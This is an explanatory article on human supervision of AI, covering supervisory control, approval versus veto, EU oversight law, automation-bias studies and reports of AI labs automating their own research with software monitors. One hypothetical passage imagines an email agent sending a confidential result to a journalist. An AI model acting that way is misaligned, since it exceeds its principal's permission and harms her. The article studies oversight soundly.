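# Human supervision of advanced AI: oversight, causal responsibility and accountability

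## How human work moves from deciding to supervising

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person reviews, approves or, if necessary, stops what an AI system does. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which a program has already marked suspicious areas, or an engineer may check a language model's code before it becomes part of a company's product. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for the systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight depends on the person being able to tell when the system has gone wrong and to act in time. It is disputed whether people can still do this when the system works faster than they do and reaches its results in ways they cannot follow.

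A person who decides a case herself has to read the file to reach a decision. A person who supervises is given a finished proposal, or a process already running, and has to work out whether anything in it needs her attention, but she can let it go ahead without opening the file.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people run automated machinery, called this second kind of work supervisory control and split it into five functions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates his account for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction. The supervisor first plans the task and how the machine should do it. She then teaches the machine the plan, which for an AI agent means configuring and prompting it. While the machine runs, she monitors it for deviations and failures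 and intervenes when she finds one. Afterwards she learns from the run what to do better next time.

Their own example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and turning down minor requests. Planning and teaching might take her an afternoon, but monitoring is harder. If she reads every reply before it goes out, she is doing her correspondence again, and the agent has saved her little beyond the typing. If she reads only a weekly summary, the agent may have sent a confidential result to a journalist before she finds out. The more a process runs by itself, the less a supervisor can monitor it without giving up the benefit of automating it, and supervisors tend to pay less attention to a process that mostly works. Baum and colleagues conclude that the useful part of supervision moves to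 planning and teaching before the run and learning after it.

Managers of people have long worked this way, setting goals and then judging results. But a manager can also ask subordinates whether they understand why a rule matters, and can rely on their years of training for much that would otherwise need spelling out. Baum and colleagues argue that neither questions nor prior training can be relied on in this way with an AI agent. This may be slightly overstated, since a current language model can explain the point of a confidentiality rule quite well. Their stronger point is that a good explanation in conversation does not guarantee how the system will behave later.

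### From approval to veto

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer measure of how much a person has handed over to a computer. Their scale has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human, and a designer can apply it separately to each stage of a task. The step that matters most for supervision is from level 5, where the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", to level 6, where it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

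Level 6 is only one step above level 5 on the scale, and the same person may sit at the same screen looking at the same proposals, but doing nothing now has a different effect. At level 5 no action goes ahead until she approves it, so proposals queue up if she is slow, whereas at level 6 a slow response lets the action go ahead unchecked. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that the scale presents this change as a difference of degree, when the human's role has changed from approving actions to stopping them.

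The pressure to take the step is constant. A level 5 process can go no faster than the people who approve, and their slowness holds it back more as the machine improves. The pressure falls first on reviewers, the people who check individual AI outputs before or after they take effect. It also reaches supervisors, who are responsible for an AI system's operation and can intervene in it, because their job may include reviewing.

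### How far the shift has gone at the AI laboratories

Some of the most detailed figures on this change come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops the GPT models. Both companies use advanced AI in their own work.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company calls it conservative because its attribution records have gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human typed. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer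 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The 80% is based on who wrote each line of code, so it includes both code for which an engineer specified every function and code for which an engineer typed a single sentence of instruction. It therefore doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic describes a change in the engineer's day from typing to directing and reviewing, and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran this tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

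Anthropic's second figure relates more directly to who is in charge. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an "R&D Automation Index". The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the upper levels. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5 it works with no human in the loop. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached level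 5.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff carry out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned a level for how much of the work AI does. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having an AI model grade this, and the lack of any standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The jump from under 1% to 26% also needs careful reading, because the index reports the share of work above a line between "close direction" and "supervision". Where that line falls is a matter of judgement, and a modest change in habits could move many tasks across it at once.

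OpenAI, by contrast, claims to have met a goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that "according to our measurements" the company has an automated research intern, defined as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, and those tasks are well short of a few days' work.

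By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was also using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio is based on running time, so eight hours an agent spends on a hopeless experiment count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. In Sheridan's terms, OpenAI's staff have kept the planning and still intervene often.

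Software does much of the monitoring at Anthropic. By Raj's account, about 30,000 agents were running on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a human. Engineers also watch the agents they launch themselves, but for most of what these agents do, software determines whether anyone on the monitoring side looks.

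All of these numbers are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The main outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks and asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

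This is consistent with an index on which most work is rated "collaborates" and about a quarter "leads". It supports the direction of Anthropic's figures but does not recalculate either percentage. Outsiders also cannot fully examine METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them as commercially necessary and as a way to avoid showing others how to go faster.

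### An invented case: one officer, 1,000 claims

Engineers at an AI laboratory are unusually well placed to supervise AI because they know the technology, write the instructions, and can usually test the results. Many other people who supervise AI have none of these advantages. The following example, in which the agency, the officer and the numbers are invented, shows what their position can look like.

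A public agency pays benefits to people who cannot work. In an ordinary week, an AI system reads 1,000 claims and proposes granting 800 and refusing 200. One officer must sign each proposal before it takes effect. Her 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, which leaves 2.4 minutes per claim if she does nothing else. If she spends one minute on each grant, she has eight for each refusal, but she hardly looks at four-fifths of the decisions she signs.

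The company that developed the system and put it on the market is its provider. The agency, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The officer is a reviewer, and she works at level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. She performs two of Sheridan's five functions, monitoring and intervening. The provider and the agency did the planning and the teaching before she arrived. She will learn from her mistakes only if someone tells her which of the claims she signed turned out to be wrong.

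Suppose she signs a refusal of a claim that should have been granted, and the claimant cannot pay the rent. People will ask who is responsible, which can mean several things. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as her duty to check a claim before she signs it. Causal responsibility is the contribution a person's choices made to an outcome. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise, and most accounts require some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, which may or may not depend on fault.

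Describing the officer's position takes three questions, and the answers can differ: does she prevent errors, does she cause the outcomes, and can she answer for them? Every refusal needs her signature, but she may not catch any of the wrong ones. The agency can summon her to explain a decision even if she never had time to read the grounds for it.

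## What a human's position in a decision allows, and what the law asks of it

At the benefits agency, no proposal takes effect until the officer signs it. People often call someone in her position a "human in the loop", and someone who watches a running process and can step in a "human on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux, who objected that the ten-level scale hides a change in the human's role, define both phrases precisely by what happens when the person does nothing.

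### Gates and switches

On their definition, a person is in the loop of a decision process, and works as a gate, if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without her contribution. A person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the process reaches a decision by default (that is, when nobody outside it intervenes) but she could prevent, change or override it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the image of a loop from discussions of decision systems. The image fits a robot, whose sensors send readings to a controller that sends commands back to the motors, and a person can join that circuit. A system that scores loan applicants has no such circuit, and they think talk of a loop obscures what the person working alongside it does. Baum and Laux agree that the spatial picture is misleading, but they keep the loop terms and define them in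 ways that don't require an actual loop.

The officer is a gate even when she signs forty grants without reading them. The word "effectively" in the definition is there for cases like hers. The AI system may have worked out the whole answer, but it has no effect on the claimant until the officer signs. Because the classification does not depend on how much thought she gives the signature, a human can be in the loop without contributing any judgement. The label "in the loop" is therefore no evidence that anyone is catching errors.

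Now suppose the agency replaces the queue with a 48-hour veto, which makes the officer a switch. If she stops five of the week's 200 refusals, she is causally necessary for what happens to those five claimants. She makes no difference to the outcome of the other 195, whether she read every file or none. Baum and Laux do not conclude that careful review is pointless. An officer who reads the files would have stopped a defective refusal, and one who doesn't read them would not. But the outcomes may be the same in both cases, so an auditor who wants to know whether the switch works has to examine what the officer does.

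A switch can also act at different times. In synchronous correction, the person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect, as the officer can in her 48 hours. The delay can be any length, so a weekly review counts if the agency holds its decisions until the review ends. In asynchronous correction, she reviews last week's decisions after they have taken effect and changes how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory correction, she sets limits before the system runs and revises them after inspecting what it did.

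A driver's control over automatic emergency braking depends on when she can intervene. The car brakes faster than she could object, so she has no synchronous control over the braking, even with her foot above the pedal. If she can adjust the brake's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, she has anticipatory control. Baum and Laux count such settings as human correction only if they concern a particular use of a live system and someone can revisit them in light of how it behaves. A threshold that the manufacturer fixed permanently is therefore ordinary design.

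The same driver may be a gate for lane changes, if the car waits for her confirmation, and a switch for the route, if the car avoids traffic unless she overrules it. So it makes no sense to say that a human is in the loop without saying which process she is part of. Even a true description can make oversight sound more complete than it is. The benefits agency, for example, could truthfully report that a human signs every decision, even if nobody supervises the separate program that picks claimants for fraud checks.

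### Whether the supervisor's judgement is her own

A person's position in a decision does not determine how she forms her judgement. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate question and test whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file could have, and they call this arrangement complementary. They call the arrangement hybrid when she could not have, as with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that shows tissue boundaries she would not otherwise perceive. Both the judge and the surgeon are gates, since nothing happens until they act.

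Baum and Laux's hardest case is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The system monitors patients and raises alarms by itself. She can override its priorities, change its thresholds or escalate a case it has missed, so she looks like a well-placed switch. They still call her position precarious, because checking a system takes some capacity for judgement that does not come from the system. Through long work with this one, her sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow its predictive models, and she relies on that sense even when she overrules an alarm.

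How much this matters depends on which of the system's mistakes she has picked up. Clinicians also learn from textbooks and senior colleagues to see danger, and a good model may have taught her to recognise patterns she used to miss. But she may now misread the same patients the model misreads, and in those cases her agreement is worth little as a second opinion. Baum and Laux give no data on how often this happens. They say that complementary and hybrid judgement differ by degree, and that where real supervisors fall between them is an empirical question.

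### What effective oversight takes

A person in the right position may still be useless as a safeguard. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whose preparation and position allow her to monitor the system consciously and, when necessary, intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, with four conditions that an effective overseer must meet.

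A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button or an objection form that nobody reads gives her none. Having no real choice also seems to change how overseers see themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

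A human overseer needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it. She also needs self-control, the ability to decide on an available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a task too dull for a normal person to concentrate on. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both check a hiring system for unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her second duty gives her a reason to leave it uncorrected.

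The benefits officer has causal power because she can decline to sign. She probably lacks epistemic access to most of the grants, since she spends only a minute on each, and by the 900th claim of the week her self-control is doubtful too. Her intentions may be excellent, but they will come under strain if the agency rates her by how fast she clears the queue. Sterz and colleagues deliberately let the context determine how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. The agency therefore can't use their definitions to decide whether eight minutes per refusal is enough.

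They also point out that, on their account, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an officer who cannot oversee effectively because she lacks one of these is not morally responsible for the failure.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, shift attention from the individual overseer to the organisation around her. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, and they distinguish at least three layers of it. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, a developer tracks the tool across many scans and retrains it when its performance drifts. In compliance oversight, a hospital official enforces legal and contractual duties,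 for instance by ordering retraining after reports from patients.

The layers matter because some errors can't be seen in a single file. Each refusal the officer reads may look defensible, even when the week's 200 refusals together show that the system turns down nearly everyone with a particular illness. Someone who looks at the totals might notice this, but the officer is very unlikely to.

Gaube and colleagues also break oversight into questions an organisation can check. Monitoring depends on whether the right information reaches the overseer, and whether she notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on whether she has the authority and skill to act, and whether a suitable action with acceptable drawbacks is available. The framework also includes different standards of success. An overseer may only have to take over when the system fails, or she may have to detect its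 errors. The most demanding standard is that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

They turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Filling it in for hiring revealed that two appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other, which is useful to know before a system goes live. However, the exercise tested whether people could use the template, and it provides no evidence that oversight designed this way reduces harm.

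### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU rule on human involvement, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with adequate safeguards, or if the person has consented.

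Read literally, the word "solely" puts any decision that a human must approve outside Article 22, so the officer's signature would be enough. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, warns that such rules may encourage organisations to add a token human to avoid them. Regulators have tried to close this gap through guidance. The EU's Article 29 Data Protection Working Party insisted that human oversight be more than a token gesture, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise said that rubber-stamping is not enough.

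In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though someone else goes on to grant or refuse the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, interpret the judgment to mean that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the final decision rested decisively on it, even if the person responsible for the loan had real power to decide otherwise.

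A bank employee who has to approve each loan is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The Court's criterion differs from theirs because it concerns how far the automated result determined the decision, and a person can be necessary for a decision but have little influence on it. This makes Article 22 harder to avoid than its wording suggests. It is also difficult to prove that the criterion is met, since outsiders can hardly establish what influenced a human decision-maker.

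Under the judgment, if the benefits agency's officer almost always follows the AI system's proposals, the system's refusals may count as automated decisions even though she signs them. The agency would then need to rely on one of the exceptions, most plausibly a statute with safeguards for claimants.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to fall into the high-risk class, which includes many uses in education, asylum and public services.

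Under the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, the provider must enable overseers to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or the absence of an automated alert, despite contrary evidence. Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

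Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list. The powers to override and halt correspond to causal power, and the requirements about understanding correspond to epistemic access, but fitting intentions have no direct counterpart. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14 covers interpreting a system's output but not its input. This omission would matter to the officer if the system had misread a claimant's medical report, because the proposed refusal might follow sensibly from the wrong facts.

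Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a working switch. They even argue that oversight is always the role of a switch, because a gate is part of the process that needs overseeing. This reading fits awkwardly with the Act's passage on automation bias, which singles out systems that provide recommendations "for decisions to be taken by natural persons". The drafters evidently expected many overseers to make the decisions themselves.

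Baum and Laux's account allows for this, since one person can hold both roles. They treat the combination as a design problem, because someone who must keep a process moving may become too involved in it to criticise it. One remedy is to place an independent overseer at a higher level, much like the systemic layer in the Dagstuhl framework. Another is to have the system show the person where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

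The duty concerning automation bias is unusual. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why the Act names only this one. The duty also looks weak as written, because people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. A provider might try to comply with a short warning in the manual.

The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload and working conditions. At the benefits agency, the deployer gives the officer 2.4 minutes per claim.

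Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so they think measures against automation bias have to work, and they would extend the duty to deployers based on the words "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26(2). This reading fits the two Articles together well, though it reads a lot into the phrase "remain aware". Stricter measures could also go too far if a provider designs its system to make overseers suspicious. They may start to reject correct outputs, and some of the harm would fall on the people whose cases they decide.

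A breach can bring a substantial fine, but somebody would have to prove it. A single wrong refusal does not show automation bias, since the officer who signed it might have made the same mistake without the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and any time stamps that suggest inattention.

Sometimes the right answer is in dispute. In one example, the provider of a hiring system considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably see no unfairness here. If she leaves the list unchanged, nobody can easily tell whether she deferred to the system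 or judged for herself.

Some systems are exempt from these duties. Article 6(3) lets a provider determine for itself that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on a system meant only to support them, and Article 14 does not apply once the provider has claimed the exemption. Complying with Articles 14 and 26 also does not by itself establish compliance with the GDPR, because a well-trained officer who knows about automation bias may still issue refusals that rest decisively on the system's output.

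The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, the benefits agency has to consider Article 22 of the GDPR but not Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

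### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing largely on experiments on automation bias and on how people override algorithms, he argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these rules expect of them. He thinks the rules therefore give false comfort, because officials who would not trust an algorithm by itself permit it once a human oversees it, even if the human does not improve the decisions.

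One of Green's main examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. To address its worries about errors, bias and due process, the Court required judges to use discretion and to see a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score must not change the sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge, and if it may, the Court's worries about its quality still stand.

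The dilemma is slightly too simple, because evidence can properly inform a decision without determining it, as a witness's testimony does. But a lawyer can cross-examine a doubtful witness, whereas a judge who reads that risk scores may contain errors cannot tell from that warning whether the score in front of her is wrong.

Green also argues that a human operator gives more powerful people someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

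A routine signature might satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions, but on Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14, an agency that can offer nothing more has not provided the effective oversight the Act requires. Sterz and colleagues, who respond to Green directly, add that research has also found operators who do catch a system's errors. They think it is too early to dismiss oversight, because no one has settled what effective oversight is.

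This is a good answer to Green's criticism of the twenty rules about solely automated decisions, but a weaker one to his criticism of meaningful oversight. He had already considered requirements that the human be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, and he argues that these either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. A statute that requires "effective" oversight does not make the overseer effective, though it does mean that a provider or deployer can be in breach when she is not. Someone would have to prove the breach, and Laux and Ruschemeier show how difficult that would be.

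Before adopting an algorithm, an agency under Green's proposal would have to justify in writing why it belongs in the decision at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could adopt it only after public review and approval. Wilson and colleagues make a similar proposal on a smaller scale, that anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" should ask what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it.

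Green and the defenders of Article 14 disagree less about the need for evidence than they first appear to. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the best approach might be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly for every high-risk system. They would accept technical standards that refer to the current state of research. The benefits agency could run a simple version of the test by slipping claims with known errors into the 1,000 and counting how many the officer catches.

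Green would keep an algorithm out of government if it violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, no matter how well the officer performed.

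## Why reviewers miss errors they are able to recognise

Some wrong refusals at the benefits agency are easy to spot. If the doctor's letter dates a claimant's illness to March and the AI system has recorded May, anyone who compares the two will see the mistake. The officer knows enough to catch it, unlike a supervisor who faces a strategy that nobody can follow. But the officer may still sign the refusal, either because she never opened the letter or because she noticed something odd and decided it was probably nothing.

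### How suspicious a reviewer has to be

Signal detection theory describes a reviewer by two quantities, her sensitivity and her threshold. Each file she reads arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong files arouse more on average, but some of them look ordinary and some correct files look odd. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by wrong files and by correct ones, in standard deviations. It measures how well she can tell them apart. Her threshold is the degree of suspicion at which she stops a file. With a higher threshold, she raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

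The best threshold depends on how common errors are. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong files. If p is the share of files that are wrong, β is (1 − p)/p, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average suspicion for a correct file. As errors become rarer, β grows and the threshold moves towards approving everything. The table shows this for an officer whose d′ is 2.

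| Share of refusals that are wrong | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Wrong refusals she stops | Correct refusals she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | ten times as high | 44% | 1.6% |

Her skill is the same in every row. If 1% of the week's 200 refusals are wrong and she treats needless checks and missed errors as equally bad, she stops about one wrong refusal every five weeks. That policy would be sensible if the two mistakes were equally bad, but a missed error is clearly worse for a claimant who cannot pay the rent. The officer, however, deals with the longer queue that needless checks create, while the claimant is the one harmed when she misses an error. Her working conditions therefore push her towards the third row even if the agency would prefer the fourth.

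Haste instead reduces the reviewer's sensitivity (d′). If 10% of refusals are wrong and quick reading cuts her d′ from 2 to 1, then by the same formula the share of wrong refusals she stops falls from 46% to under 5%.

Volunteers in experiments miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced the effect to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, with no change in their ability to distinguish targets from other objects.

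A reviewer at work doesn't know the system's error rate, p, and has to estimate it from experience. A good track record lowers her estimate, as it should, but the record she remembers is better than the true one, because she counts each error she missed as a case the system got right unless somebody tells her otherwise.

### Omission, commission and tiredness

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by an international group of experts, also distinguishes them. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer signs a proposed refusal that the doctor's letter contradicts. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, if the agency's software marks doubtful claims in red, the officer may pass an unmarked claim that she would have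 questioned if the software didn't mark claims.

Vigilance decline looks similar to automation bias from the outside. A guard who watches a quiet monitor for hours gets worse at noticing things, even if no machine is advising him. Automation bias is a response to a machine's output or its failure to flag something, and it can affect a rested reviewer in the first minute of her shift. In a laboratory experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick traced omission errors to declining vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to a failure to take contrary information into account and partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement.

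A break might therefore help with the first problem but do little for the second. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 account by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which nonetheless traces both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will give less attention to the one that rarely goes wrong, and this is usually the right choice.

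### Experiments with wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

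The comparison is not with unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping the readers. The researchers also made up the AI product, and hardly any hospital would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases. Still, the very experienced readers got more than half of those 12 cases wrong on average, and they evidently needed little persuasion to trust the product.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare readers with their own unaided work. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers in each group, this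 is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't.

Those readers raised false alarms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts older research on computer-aided detection that also found a more dangerous error, in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had recognised unaided. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain these misses.

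*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which the error was about as easy to find as possible. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grader, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

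When the 5 was harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. That is a gap of about 14%, but Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. When the 5 was lenient, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

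Seeing any proposed mark may well have affected teachers more than the AI label did, although the label's effect is the headline result. Teachers could have worked out the fair mark from the list, but even those who believed they were correcting a colleague remained well short of it. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice and some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. Reviewers who start from a finished proposal may stay too close to it, no matter who made it.

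I doubt that most of the label's effect came from the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, as Goulas and colleagues claim. They asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human. Each teacher also graded just one exercise, in an online survey that affected no real student. A teacher grading her own pupil might check more carefully, but she would also have many other papers to mark and no list of which answers were correct.

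### When people ignore the advice

Review can also fail for reasons other than excessive trust. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a trust game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

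One group decided without AI, a second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by consistently following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

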